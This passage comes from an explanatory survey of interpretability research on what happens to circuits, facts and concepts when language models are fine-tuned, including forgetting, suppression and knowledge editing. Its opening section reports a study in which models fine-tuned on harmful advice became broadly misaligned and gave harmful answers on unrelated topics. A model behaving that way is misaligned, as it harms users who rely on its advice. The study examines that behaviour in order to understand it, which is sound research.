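Comparing models fine-tuned separately from the same parent can show whether the parent influences where new behaviour develops. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. All three showed emergent misalignment, giving harmful answers to questions outside their training topics.

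For each sibling, Haseeb and Tahir estimated a direction that separates its activations on harmful responses from those on acceptable ones. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from the sibling into the parent and measured how far this moved the parent's activation at layer 23 towards that direction. They ranked all 368 heads in the earlier layers by the size of this shift.

Three heads appeared in the top five for every sibling. If the rankings were unrelated, we would expect the three lists to share about 0.001 heads. All the top-five heads were in layers 17 to 22, so heads close to layer 23 may have been more likely to rank highly. But even if only the 96 heads in those six layers could have made the top five, the expected number shared would be about 0.01.

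The heads also affected what the models wrote. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each sibling's top five heads with the parent's output while the sibling generated answers:

| Training topic | Misaligned answers | With the parent's outputs at the top five heads | With the parent's outputs at five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
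| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers were at least as coherent as before, so the rest of each sibling could still use the parent's outputs. For the medical sibling, random heads also reduced misalignment a little, so the effect specific to the top five heads is smaller.

One experiment copied the three shared heads' outputs between siblings to test whether these heads did similar work. It measured how strongly each sibling preferred a harmful response over an acceptable one. On average, another sibling's outputs restored between 59% and 119% of the effect of the sibling's own heads. The heads are therefore partly interchangeable between siblings, which is better evidence of a common mechanism than their position alone.

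These generation and transfer tests used only nine prompts, and the medical sibling generated all the responses for the transfer test. The heads' outputs may also have differed only because their inputs differed, as with other cross-model patches.

The experiment suggests that the parent's structure limits where fine-tuning puts a new behaviour. Fine-tuning on three different datasets changed the same few heads, presumably because these heads could already influence the kind of answer the parent gave. Fine-tuning may reuse existing heads even when it produces behaviour that the parent rarely shows. Whether the resulting circuit counts as old or new depends on whether we identify it by its heads or by what it does.

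### What persists in heads, edges and algorithms

Important heads have been the most stable part of the circuits in these experiments, but this may be partly because fine-tuning is short. Wang and colleagues, for example, used datasets of 2,000 to 5,000 problems. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of pretraining. Over this much longer training, some functions moved to different heads, while the overall algorithm stayed the same. Developers therefore have less reason to expect the old heads to keep their functions after continued pretraining on a large body of documents than after brief fine-tuning.

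Changes in a circuit's edges are harder to judge than changes in its heads. Lists of edges differ more between the two versions, but they also vary more between searches of the same model, and none of these studies checks whether the versions differ more than repeated searches with the same kind of prompt do. The circuit's broad location is more stable. In the models that Pandere and colleagues studied, the median layer of the important heads moved by at most two. Owusu and colleagues found that edge importance stayed concentrated in the same regions of the network after instruction tuning, even where individual edges did not transfer.

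Whether a model keeps its algorithm seems to depend on which behaviour the new training rewards. Training Llama-7B on arithmetic did not require it to track boxes differently, and its algorithm for doing so stayed the same. Training GPT-2 to repeat the wrong name directly penalised the old algorithm, which changed within a few passes, though the model still used many of the same heads. During longer pretraining, by contrast, an algorithm stayed the same but moved to other heads.

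These experiments leave a large gap because none of them taught a model something new about a familiar thing and then examined the circuit for an older fact about it. Box tracking and the John and Mary sentences require the model to copy a word from the prompt, not recall facts about the world. The Messi prompts do involve stored facts, but instruction tuning was not meant to change those facts or add to them.

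Several of the comparisons also covered only attention heads. Prakash and colleagues treated every MLP block as part of the circuit, so comparing their lists of heads could not reveal a change inside an MLP block. If fine-tuning altered how a block responds to "elephant", the same heads could still carry its output to the answer, and a researcher comparing only heads would conclude that the circuit had survived.

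## Do old facts and concepts survive when new facts are learned?

Cognitive scientists tested this in the 1990s on a network small enough to examine in full. The psychologist David Rumelhart had designed it to learn simple facts about living things. It receives a name and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", and should activate every correct completion, here "grow", "move" and "fly". Each name has its own input unit, which produces a pattern across eight hidden units. After 500 passes through the facts, robins and canaries had similar patterns, as did salmon and sunfish, and all four differed clearly from the trees and flowers.

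### Teaching a small network about penguins

The researchers then taught the network that a penguin is a bird that can swim but not fly. When they trained it on the penguin facts alone, it learned them quickly but began to make mistakes about the other animals. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, it learned about penguins more slowly but stayed nearly as accurate on the old facts.

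The mistakes come from the overlap between the patterns. Suppose the robin's pattern is (1, 0), the penguin's is (0.8, 0.6), and the weights into the "fly" output are (1, 0). The score for flying is the dot product of the pattern and the weights, which is 1 for the robin and 0.8 for the penguin. Training on the penguin alone moves the weights in the direction opposite to the penguin's pattern until its score reaches zero, at (0.36, −0.48). This also lowers the robin's score to 0.36. The weights (1, −1.33) would also give the penguin a score of zero, but they leave the robin's at 1. Mixed training finds weights like these because whenever the robin's score drops, training on the robin examples raises it again.

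The same overlap can also help the network generalize. Researchers trained the network on the old facts plus one new fact, that a sparrow is a bird. The sparrow's pattern came to resemble those of the robin and the canary, and the network could then answer other questions about sparrows that it had not been trained on.

In the penguin example, the robin's pattern never changes. Gradient descent adjusts a weight only if the unit feeding it is active, so training on penguins alone doesn't change the weights from the robin's input unit. The damage must come mainly from later weights, which all the animals share. In a language model, the robin's representation is less protected, because many of the weights that build it also help build the penguin's.

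### When the answer goes but the fact remains

A language model can stop giving an old answer for two reasons. It may still hold the information but no longer turn it into the answer, which is called suppression. Or its representation may have changed so that the information is damaged or gone. Training only on new facts can reverse suppression, but it can't restore old facts that the model no longer holds.

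Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found a partial reversal of this kind in OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They tracked 422 facts from CounterFact, a standard collection of facts such as companies' headquarters and people's citizenship. The model initially recalled 87% of them. The researchers then fine-tuned it on new facts without repeating any old ones.

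In one set of runs, the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages. In the other, they were about real products whose manufacturers the model had not already learned. No new answer began with the same token as an old one. The last column of the table gives recall after the weight edit explained below.

| New facts | Step | New facts recalled | Old facts recalled | Old facts recalled after the edit |
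|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 3% | 28% | 77% |
| Invented people | 400 | 90% | 38% | 70% |
| Real products | 80 | 46% | 73% | 88% |
| Real products | 400 | 100% | 55% | 79% |

When the model was trained on invented people, its recall of old facts collapsed while it had learned almost no new ones. Recall partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, then slowly declined again. When the model was trained on real products, recall fell more gradually but never recovered, and it kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. Despite the lack of recovery, the model trained on products still recalled more old facts at step 400 than the one trained on invented people.

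Recall of old facts also rose briefly at the start of training, from 87% to about 93%, although the training included none of them. For 47 of the 54 facts the model first got wrong, it already ranked the right answer above every other possible answer, but it ranked a word that was not an answer even higher. Training on documents full of facts made answers in general more likely. Every fact that became correct during this rise was one of the 47.

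### A shift common to all the old facts

Palit and colleagues attribute the collapse to a shift in activations that all the old facts share. The prompts for the new facts are worded like each other and like the prompts for the old facts, but the new answers all come from a set that the old facts don't use. Each training step on a new fact therefore also moves the activations for old facts in a direction that favours the new answers.

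Suppose that the right answer to an old question has a logit of 8, the highest-scoring wrong old answer has 5, and the highest-scoring new answer has 4. If the shift adds 6 to the logit of every new answer, the highest reaches 10 and overtakes the right answer. But the right answer still leads the next old answer by 3, and subtracting 6 from the logit of every new answer would put it back on top.

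Palit and colleagues tested whether old facts survive fine-tuning in a small transformer that they trained from scratch on two groups of 2,000 invented people. The answers for each group came from a different half of the possible answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second group's half. Recall for the first group fell to 12%, but for 86% of that group's facts, the model still ranked the right answer first among the answers in the group's half. When they subtracted the average change in the logits, only a slow decline in recall remained. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall did not collapse.

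A simpler model with two layers of weights explains the speed of the collapse. The input for fact i is:

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

Here μ is a direction common to all facts, eᵢ is a random direction specific to fact i, and α sets how much the inputs have in common. The dot product of any two inputs is then about α. With n new facts, the average error moves every activation with weight α, while the error on a single fact moves its own activation with weight 1/n. In the simulations, α was 0.5 and n was 128, so the average error had 64 times the weight of the error on a single fact. The model therefore learns where the new answers lie long before it learns which answer belongs to which person.

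The recovery depends on normalization, a step that rescales each activation to a fixed length before the readout. Suppose the part of an activation specific to one new fact has length 3, and the shift adds a perpendicular part of length 4. The total length is 5, so after rescaling to length 1, the specific part has length 0.6 instead of 1. Shrinking the specific part helps while it still points to a wrong answer, so training increases the shift. Once the specific part points to the right answer, the shrinking becomes harmful, so training reduces the shift, and the old activations move back too. In the two-layer model, the old facts never recovered without normalization.

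The results differ for real products because their names give clues about the answer. A car probably comes from a carmaker. What the new facts have in common therefore still helps the model choose between answers, so training does not undo the shift. This explanation fits the results, but the two sets of facts also differ in other ways, and Palit and colleagues studied only one pretrained model.

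The edit in the table is their strongest evidence that much of the loss in OLMo was suppression. For each of 112 weight matrices, they calculated the total change since the start of fine-tuning and removed its largest component, which typically accounted for about 15% of the change's squared size. Removing a random component of the same size did not affect the old facts.

At step 400, the edit also reduced recall of the new facts, the manufacturers, from 100% to 66%, so it might simply have returned the model to an earlier point in training. To check, the researchers compared the edited model with the unedited model at the point when it first recalled 66% of the new facts. The unedited model recalled 72% of the old facts, and the edited model recalled 79%. The edit therefore did more than undo some of the training, but by this comparison its benefit is much smaller than the table suggests.

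In the small transformer, the weights that determine what attention heads write accounted for 84% of the shift, and the weights that determine where they attend accounted for 11%, so a list of attention patterns would have missed most of it.

The model recovered old facts even though the activations for those facts did not return to their original values. The shift shared by the old facts shrank, but each fact's activation kept drifting in its own way, and this individual drift eventually became larger than the shared shift. In a version of the transformer with MLP blocks, recall rose from 53% back up to 93% before declining again, so most answers were correct while the activations were still changing.

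### Fast suppression and slow drift

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used an artificial grammar to separate suppression from changes in representation. Every sequence starts as one symbol. Rules replace each symbol with a pair of symbols, and after four rounds there are 16 tokens. In the main experiment, each symbol had six interchangeable pairs, much as "elephant" and "pachyderm" can name the same animal. No two symbols shared a pair, so the original symbols could always be worked out from the tokens.

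The researchers trained small transformers on the full grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of the six pairs for each symbol. This gave the models a reason to stop producing the other three pairs but no reason to stop understanding them. To test production, the researchers counted how often the models' own sequences used a removed pair. To test understanding, they took a sequence, swapped one permitted pair for a removed pair with the same meaning, and compared the activations:

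q = average of [ĥ(x) · ĥ(Rx)] ÷ d

Here x is the original sequence, Rx is the sequence after the swap, ĥ is an activation with each coordinate standardised, and d is the number of coordinates. If the model treats the two pairs as equivalent, q is close to 1. For comparison, the researchers measured q after replacing the symbol itself with a different one.

The share of removed pairs in the models' output quickly fell from half to almost zero, but q stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training. At about the time q began to fall, the models also became worse at predicting the end of sequences that contained removed pairs earlier on. Until then, they could still use these pairs to predict what came next, even though they almost never produced them.

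Luo and colleagues attribute the slow change to noise. Each training step uses a random batch of text, so part of every weight update is random. Their optimiser takes steps of roughly the same size η, the learning rate, however large the gradient is. If every step points the same way, a weight moves about ηt in t steps. If the directions are random, it moves only about η√t. To move a distance D therefore takes:

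- D/η steps for a consistent push
- (D/η)² steps for random noise

Tripling the learning rate should make the first kind of change three times as fast and the second nine times as fast. Across the three learning rates the researchers tried, suppression followed the first rule and loss of representation followed the second. They also changed the training loss so that it stopped penalising tokens that were already very unlikely. Production of the removed pairs then levelled off at a small value, but q fell on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression did not cause the damage to the representations. Pulling the weights towards their original values delayed the damage, and a strong enough pull prevented it for the whole run without stopping the suppression.

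### What the probe does not show

Luo and colleagues' q compares two inputs within a single version of the model. Like CKA, it can stay at 1 after a rotation that makes the base model's probes fail. A high q therefore shows that two expressions still share a representation, but that representation may differ from the base model's.

Even when q is low, the model may still represent the symbol behind a removed pair, but along a different direction from the one it uses for permitted pairs. A linear probe's score fell in a similar way, but the researchers trained the probe only on permitted pairs, and one trained on the removed pairs might still have worked. The model's worse predictions are stronger evidence of a real loss, because they show that the model itself could no longer use the removed pairs as well.

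In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced all the rules at one level with new ones and used a related probe to measure how strongly the activations depend on the symbols of the new grammar. They caution that this probe measures adaptation to the new rules and does not establish that the old representations are completely lost. This experiment is closer to learning new facts than the main one, which only removed rules. The clearest evidence for two timescales therefore comes from narrowing a model's training data rather than teaching it something new.

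Relearning speed is another test, because a model that still has the old representations should recover quickly. After the fast suppression, the transformers relearned the removed rules at the upper three levels much faster than a new network learned them. Much later, relearning was still faster only at the top level. But relearning had already begun to slow while the linear probe was still almost perfect, because further training made the removed pairs less and less likely, and so harder to relearn. Slow relearning can therefore result from deep suppression as well as from a lost representation.

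The pattern also appeared in natural language. Luo and colleagues trained a model of about 34 million parameters on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It largely stopped writing French within 100 steps. At that point it could relearn French almost immediately, but after 1,000 steps relearning took much longer. They also trained two Qwen2.5-Coder models to use one style of code formatting, but found a similar separation only in limited cases.

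The two studies disagree about what causes the slow loss. Luo and colleagues attribute it to random noise, while Palit and colleagues attribute it to a consistent push that moves each old fact towards the answers of the new facts most similar to it. Repeating the OLMo experiment at several learning rates could help decide between them. Tripling the rate should make the slow decline about nine times as fast if noise is responsible, but only about three times as fast if a consistent push is. The cause matters for what a model knows about elephants, for example, because a consistent push would do the most damage when the new facts are about similar animals.

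### Circuits while a model learns new facts

Similarity between new facts and existing knowledge seems to matter, though it can help as well as harm. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of GPT-2, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5 models on biographies of invented people. The models learned more readily when the new facts extended something they already knew than when the subject was completely new.

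Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, found the opposite effect among concepts that a model learns together. They took facts about real concepts, such as dogs, replaced the names with invented words, and trained models on each concept alongside 100 others. In GPT-2 Large, the average probability of the right answer was 0.76 when the other concepts were the least related, but 0.58 when they were the most related. Llama and Qwen models showed the same order. The circuits for closely related concepts also tended to share more edges. This would explain the interference if the concepts compete for the same connections, as the robin and penguin do, but the study did not test this explanation by changing the shared edges.

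Both studies followed circuits through training by repeating an EAP-IG search at successive checkpoints. Ou and colleagues describe two phases. In the first, the circuit for the new facts forms, and its importance concentrates in fewer edges. In the second, the list of edges changes little but the circuit works better. In GPT-2 small, the shift between phases came at the seventh pass through the data. Edge lists from after the shift eventually performed 54% better, on average, than lists from before it.

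The overlap between each checkpoint's circuit and the final one rose throughout training. Some rise is inevitable because the final circuit has an overlap of 1 with itself. The study also has no baseline from repeating the circuit search on a single checkpoint. Ou and colleagues infer that the middle and later layers first learn to extract the answer, and that the lower layers then enrich their representation of the subject. This second phase is more relevant to old concepts, because the representation of a subject such as an elephant could still be changing after the circuit's list of edges had settled.

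Yao and colleagues also measured forgetting. After teaching GPT-2 Large the renamed concepts, they trained it on unrelated biographies and recorded how far the logit of each right answer fell. Logits tended to fall further for concepts with denser circuits, which contain more of the possible connections between components (a correlation of 0.46). But the logits for these concepts had also tended to rise more during learning (0.45), and a logit that has risen by 10 has further to fall than one that has risen by 2. Circuit density may therefore mostly indicate how well the model had learned the concept.

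During forgetting, the circuits' density rose briefly, then declined and levelled off. Density describes a circuit's shape, so it cannot show whether the remaining edges are the original ones or still carry the same concept. Neither study traced an old fact's circuit to see whether it survived, or whether the model came to use it for the new facts.

Density still helped in choosing what to repeat. Yao and colleagues taught GPT-2 Large recent real-world facts and then trained it on biographies. Without repetition, it answered 1.9% of questions about the recent facts correctly. Repeating a random 1% of the earlier material raised this to 11.8%, and choosing the 1% with the densest circuits raised it to 22.5%. The random 1% could add only about one percentage point by itself, so repetition probably also helped the model recall facts it did not see again.

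In the two-layer model, Palit and colleagues found that repeating 16 of the 128 old facts raised recall of the other 112 from 17% to 50% at the lowest point of the collapse, but only from 54% to 62% by the end of training. This suggests that the repeated facts counteract the shift common to all the old facts but can't correct the drift specific to each of the others. Mixing old facts with new ones, as in the penguin experiment, therefore best protects the facts included in the mix.

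### Telling suppression from a changed concept

Researchers need to test a model's activations separately from its answers, because either may change without the other. Suppose a model has been trained on the fact that elephants are afraid of mice, and is then fine-tuned on new facts about animals. It may now give the wrong answer about mice but still represent elephants exactly as before, as most of the small transformer's hidden facts suggest. The activation behind the answer may also have moved even if the model still answers correctly.

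The most informative test is whether a probe trained on the base model still separates elephants from other animals in the fine-tuned model. The researcher should first subtract the average change in activation across many animals, because a shared shift could push every score past the probe's threshold without changing the differences between animals. A second probe, trained on the fine-tuned model, then tests whether that model represents the distinction in another direction.

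| Answer about mice | Base model's probe | New probe | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Works | Works | Suppression: the model represents elephants as before but no longer gives the answer |
| Wrong | Fails | Works | The model still represents elephants, but along a different direction |
| Wrong | Fails | Fails | The representation is lost, at least at this layer |
| Right | Works | Works | No change that the probes can detect |
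| Right | Fails | Works | The representation has moved, and the model can still use it |

The test texts should include elephants without their usual attributes, in case a probe relies on those attributes instead of a label. Cross-model patching can then test whether the model uses the information the probe detects. If copying the base model's elephant activation into the fine-tuned model restores the right answer about mice, the later layers can still produce that answer, and the error came from the activation they were receiving.

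## Do new facts attach to the concept the model already has?

Suppose developers fine-tune a model on documents stating that elephants are allergic to mint, an invented fact. If the model ties the allergy to its existing concept of an elephant, circuits that already read the concept should be able to use the allergy, and the model should give correct answers that the documents never mention. It should advise a zookeeper not to give an elephant peppermint tea, and it should answer "mint" when asked what the largest land animal is allergic to. If the model has tied the allergy only to the wording of the documents, it will complete their sentences correctly but fail both of these tests.

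Models can memorize facts without being able to use them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of them. The model had memorized the biographies almost perfectly but could answer almost no questions about the other half. It did better when the biographies stated each fact in several different ways.

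The form of the question matters too. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves, for a very small model, that fine-tuning on some facts can make others accessible, provided the examples cover enough of the relations and wordings through which pretraining stored the facts. A model that fails a question about mint may have stored the fact in a usable form but not learned to retrieve it for that kind of question.

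### Which components store a fact and which use it

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, studied consequences that combine a new fact with an old one. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B, an open model, on two kinds of invented fact:

- **Home cities.** The model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo. It already knows that people in Tokyo speak Japanese, so it should be able to name the language of John Doe's city.
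- **Mayors.** The model learns that John Doe is the mayor of London. It already knows that Tower Bridge is in London, so it should be able to name the mayor of the city that contains Tower Bridge.

The model drew both kinds of conclusion after training only on the facts. Feng and colleagues explain this with what they call extractive structures. In the home-city example, upstream components build a representation of John Doe from the prompt. Informative components, which store the new fact in their changed weights, map that representation to Tokyo. Downstream components then map Tokyo to Japanese.

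To find these components, they measure R, the log-probability of the right answer, and estimate how it changes when they alter one component of the base model:

informative score = R with the component's fine-tuned weights − R in the base model

downstream score = R with the component's old weights but its fine-tuned input − R in the base model

Suppose that R is −5 in the base model and rises to −3 when a late MLP block receives the input it would get after fine-tuning. The block's downstream score is then 2. Because the block still has its old weights, a high downstream score is direct evidence that an old part of the model can use the new fact. The upstream score measures how much more disabling a component lowers R when the later layers have their fine-tuned weights.

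For home cities, the informative components were mostly early and middle MLP blocks at the tokens of the person's name, and the downstream components were in the late layers at the last token. For mayors, the upstream components were early and middle MLP blocks at the landmark's name, and late MLP blocks at the last token held the new fact. Both patterns suggest that the model recalls one fact and then the other.

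Feng and colleagues tested this by freezing some of the model's 32 layers during fine-tuning. The table gives the average rank of the right answer among the possible answers. A rank of 0 is best, and the model scored about 9 without fine-tuning.

| Frozen layers | Home cities: fact | Home cities: consequence | Mayors: fact | Mayors: consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
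| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |

The model learned the facts perfectly in every case, but it could use them only if they were stored in the right layers. The same should apply to the elephant's allergy. To answer the question about peppermint tea, the model has to retrieve "mint" early enough for later layers to connect it with peppermint. To answer the question about the largest land animal, it has to retrieve the allergy after identifying the animal as an elephant. A model with only one concept of an elephant could therefore still fail one of these questions because it stored the allergy in the wrong layers.

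*Dynamic Weight Grafting* copied selected weights from a fine-tuned model into its base model and also found two routes for retrieving new facts. The fine-tuned model can add the new information while it processes the name of a person or thing, or recall it at the last token before the answer. Some facts needed both routes, while for others either was enough.

Feng and colleagues also found that the consequences followed only at certain learning rates, and reported results from the rates that worked most reliably. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that a fact has not attached to an old concept.

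### Why the order of training matters

A downstream component can use a new fact only if fine-tuning writes it in a form that the component can read. Feng and colleagues think models learn to match the writing and reading of facts when pretraining presents a consequence of a fact they already know. The model can then learn to derive the consequence from the stored fact instead of memorizing it separately. If the consequence comes before the fact, the model can only memorize it, because it has no stored fact to derive it from.

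To test this, they assigned a random animal to each city and invented two relations, "dax" and "wug". If John Doe "dax" Tokyo and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then John Doe "wug" the tiger. They trained models on "dax" facts and their "wug" consequences in different orders, then taught them "dax" facts about new people. All the models had learned the original training material, but those that had seen the facts first, or facts and consequences mixed together, were much better at inferring the new people's animals than those that had seen the consequences first. The effect also appeared in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B.

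If the model learns the facts first and then how to use them, the weight changes from the second stage should also work with different facts. Feng and colleagues trained another copy of the model on facts that assigned the same people to other cities, then added those weight changes:

grafted weights = weights after the other facts + (weights after the original facts and consequences − weights after the original facts)

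The average rank of the right animal for the reassigned cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13. It was 8.38 in a control that added the changes from training on the original consequences alone. The grafted model also ranked the original animals fairly well, at 3.30, so the second stage had taught it some of the consequences by rote as well as a way to derive them.

This does not explain all the generalization, because models trained on the consequences first still improved slightly on new people. Feng and colleagues do not know why.

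Combining two new facts is harder than combining a new one with an old one. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models completely failed to combine two invented facts learned separately in fine-tuning, unless they could write out the intermediate step. They had some success without writing it out when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Feng and colleagues' account suggests that this is because pretraining had given the models practice in using old facts, but not in using the second new fact. The studies also differ in their facts and training methods, so this comparison is only suggestive.

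### When fine-tuning adds a single vector

Some fine-tuning generalizes for a simpler reason. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B with LoRA on tasks that never state what the model should infer. In one task, the model learns to choose the riskier of two options and is then tested on whether it describes itself as risky. In another, it learns distances and directions from "City 12345" to real cities and is then asked for the city's real name and other facts about it.

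Wang and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on a single layer and recorded what it added to the activations at 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of these 40 vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the adapter was adding vectors along nearly the same line, varying mainly in size and sign. They then trained a fixed vector to replace the adapter. It generalized at least as well as LoRA, except on a task with a hidden trigger, where both methods generalized poorly. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) later used a similar approach to recover a fine-tuned behaviour with a single vector.

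Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model already represents the general concept, such as riskiness, and that its circuits use this representation for many tasks. Fine-tuning moves the activations towards the concept, and the existing circuits then produce the new behaviour. If that is right, the training attaches new behaviour to an old concept without building a new circuit.

Teaching a model that elephants are allergic to mint takes a more selective change than adding a vector to every text, which would make the model treat giraffes as allergic to mint too. In the city task, Wang and colleagues added their fixed vector only at the tokens of the code name. For elephants, an MLP block could read the elephant direction and add a vector for a mint allergy. The model's old allergy circuits could use that vector without changing, but the link from elephants to mint would be new.

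The trained vectors are hard to match with old concepts. For the city task, an obvious candidate is the activation for "London" minus the activation for "City 12345". This difference worked well in early layers, but the trained vectors usually had very low cosine similarity with the corresponding difference. Vectors from training runs with different random seeds also had fairly low cosine similarity with each other.

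Vectors with low cosines between them can still act on the same concept. Suppose an old circuit reads along the direction (1, 0, 0), and two training runs add the vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3). Both raise the circuit's reading by 1, but the cosine between them is 0.1. A researcher who compared only the vectors could wrongly conclude that the second run had created a new concept of London. The vectors might instead affect different circuits that lead to the same answers. Measuring which heads and MLP blocks respond to each vector would distinguish these explanations.

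### Teaching a model that Paris goes with the crab

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, asked which old knowledge can support new facts. They took a relation the model already knew, such as the continent of a place, and replaced each answer with a random animal. If "crab" replaces "Europe" and "zebra" replaces "Asia", Paris is paired with the crab and Tokyo with the zebra. They fine-tuned the model on some of these pairs, presenting them as emblems in a novel and not mentioning continents. Then they tested it on places not in those pairs, such as Munich, which it could get right only by using a regularity it had learned before fine-tuning.

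They repeated this with 70 relations in eleven open models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, and recorded three numbers for each relation:

- **Generalization** is the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the new relation for held-out subjects, such as Munich.
- **Recall** is the original model's accuracy on the old relation, such as naming the continent of Paris.
- **Pre-linearity** is how accurately a linear probe predicts the old answer from the original model's activation at the subject's name, minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

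All three give each possible answer equal weight, so a model that is right about all 90 European towns and wrong about all 10 Asian towns has an accuracy of 50%, not 90%. The probe uses only 16 directions of the activation, and Mehri and Schütze test it on subjects it was not trained on.

In all eleven models, relations that the probe could decode well before fine-tuning also tended to generalize well afterwards. The table gives the range of correlations.

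| Measure before fine-tuning | Correlation with generalization | After controlling for the other measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-linearity | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 | 0.40 to 0.58 |

A model may therefore recall two relations equally well but generalize much better when trained on one of them. Pre-linearity still had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.82 with generalization after Mehri and Schütze controlled jointly for recall, the number of answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects appear in a large pretraining dataset. The result doesn't depend on using animals as labels or on the random seed. On the smallest model, the correlation was 0.91 to 0.93 with 13 other kinds of label, such as artefacts, and 0.92 or 0.93 in three runs with different random assignments.

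The model's mistakes also resembled the probe's predictions. If the fine-tuned model wrongly assigns Munich to the zebra, the corresponding old answer is Asia. Mehri and Schütze checked whether the corresponding old answer was among the probe's top three for that subject, and divided the credit when other explanations predicted the same mistake. The probe left most errors unexplained, but it accounted for 21.5% of them, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled the wrong answers. The original model's own top three answers accounted for fewer errors, 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

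The strong correlation is less surprising given that the probe and the fine-tuned model both learn to sort the same training subjects into the same groups, then extend those groups to new subjects. If fine-tuning mostly taught the model a new readout of the activation for "Paris", the model should succeed on the same relations as the probe. If the model instead learned to recall "Europe" and then convert that to "crab", we would expect recall to predict generalization better than it does. The results therefore favour a new readout of an existing representation over an extra step at the end of an old circuit.

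But these are correlations, and fine-tuning changed all of each model's weights. A direct test would keep the directions that the probe uses to identify continents out of the activations throughout fine-tuning, then check whether the model could still extend the emblems to Munich. If it could, the new relation would not depend on those directions.

### Do edited facts reach their consequences?

Knowledge editing changes a particular fact in a model, often by altering a small set of its weights. An edit that changes a country's prime minister, for example, should also change the model's answer about which party the prime minister leads. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called these further changes ripple effects and introduced a benchmark for them, RippleEdits, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They found that leading editing methods often failed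 to update related facts. A simple method that put the new fact in the prompt and left the weights unchanged did best.

RippleEdits tests several kinds of consequences of an edit. One kind uses another name for the same subject, such as "pachyderm" for "elephant", to test whether a fact depends on a particular word. Later studies differ on which kind is hardest. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models do worst on questions that combine two facts, while *ChainEdit* (2025) describes logical generalization as the most challenging category.

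Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, compared the success of ripple effects with gradient similarity. For a small training step of size η on a new fact A, the change in the model's error on a consequence B is approximately:

change in B's error = −η (gradient of A's error · gradient of B's error)

Suppose the error gradients for the new fact and its consequence both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.8. A small gradient step on the new fact that lowers its error by 0.10 also lowers the error on the consequence by about 0.08. If the gradients are perpendicular, the step leaves the error on the consequence about the same. The gradients could align because both answers depend on the same representation of elephants or because both contain the word "mint", so alignment alone does not show that the answers share a concept.

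*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compares editing methods on questions that combine two to four facts. ROME edits a location where the model is thought to store the fact. LoRA trains adapters across the whole model. CaKE trains the model on extra questions that require using the edited fact. The paper's own method, MCircKE, finds the circuit for a question that combines several facts and applies LoRA only to that circuit. The table gives accuracy on the edited fact, then on its consequences.

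| Method | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 62% / 13% | 52% / 23% |
| LoRA | 53% / 26% | 48% / 10% |
| CaKE | 77% / 41% | 85% / 56% |
| MCircKE | 74% / 49% | 85% / 59% |

After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL recalls the new fact fairly often but rarely uses it. Zhao and colleagues call these "orphaned facts". When they applied MCircKE to GPT-2 XL, they trained only on the edited fact, without examples of its consequences, so changing weights in the right places clearly helps a model use what it learns. But they chose those places using a question that already combined the relevant facts, so this is weaker evidence of spontaneous generalization than Feng and colleagues' experiments, which trained on the facts alone.

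Zhao and colleagues think ordinary edits fail because they change the stored fact but not the routes that use it. In one example from GPT-2 Large, the circuit for a two-step question included middle- and late-layer components that were missing from the circuit for a single fact. But Feng and colleagues' freezing experiment suggests that the old routes may instead work, and that the edit puts the fact where they can't access it. MCircKE could solve either problem, because it can change both the stored fact and the routes.

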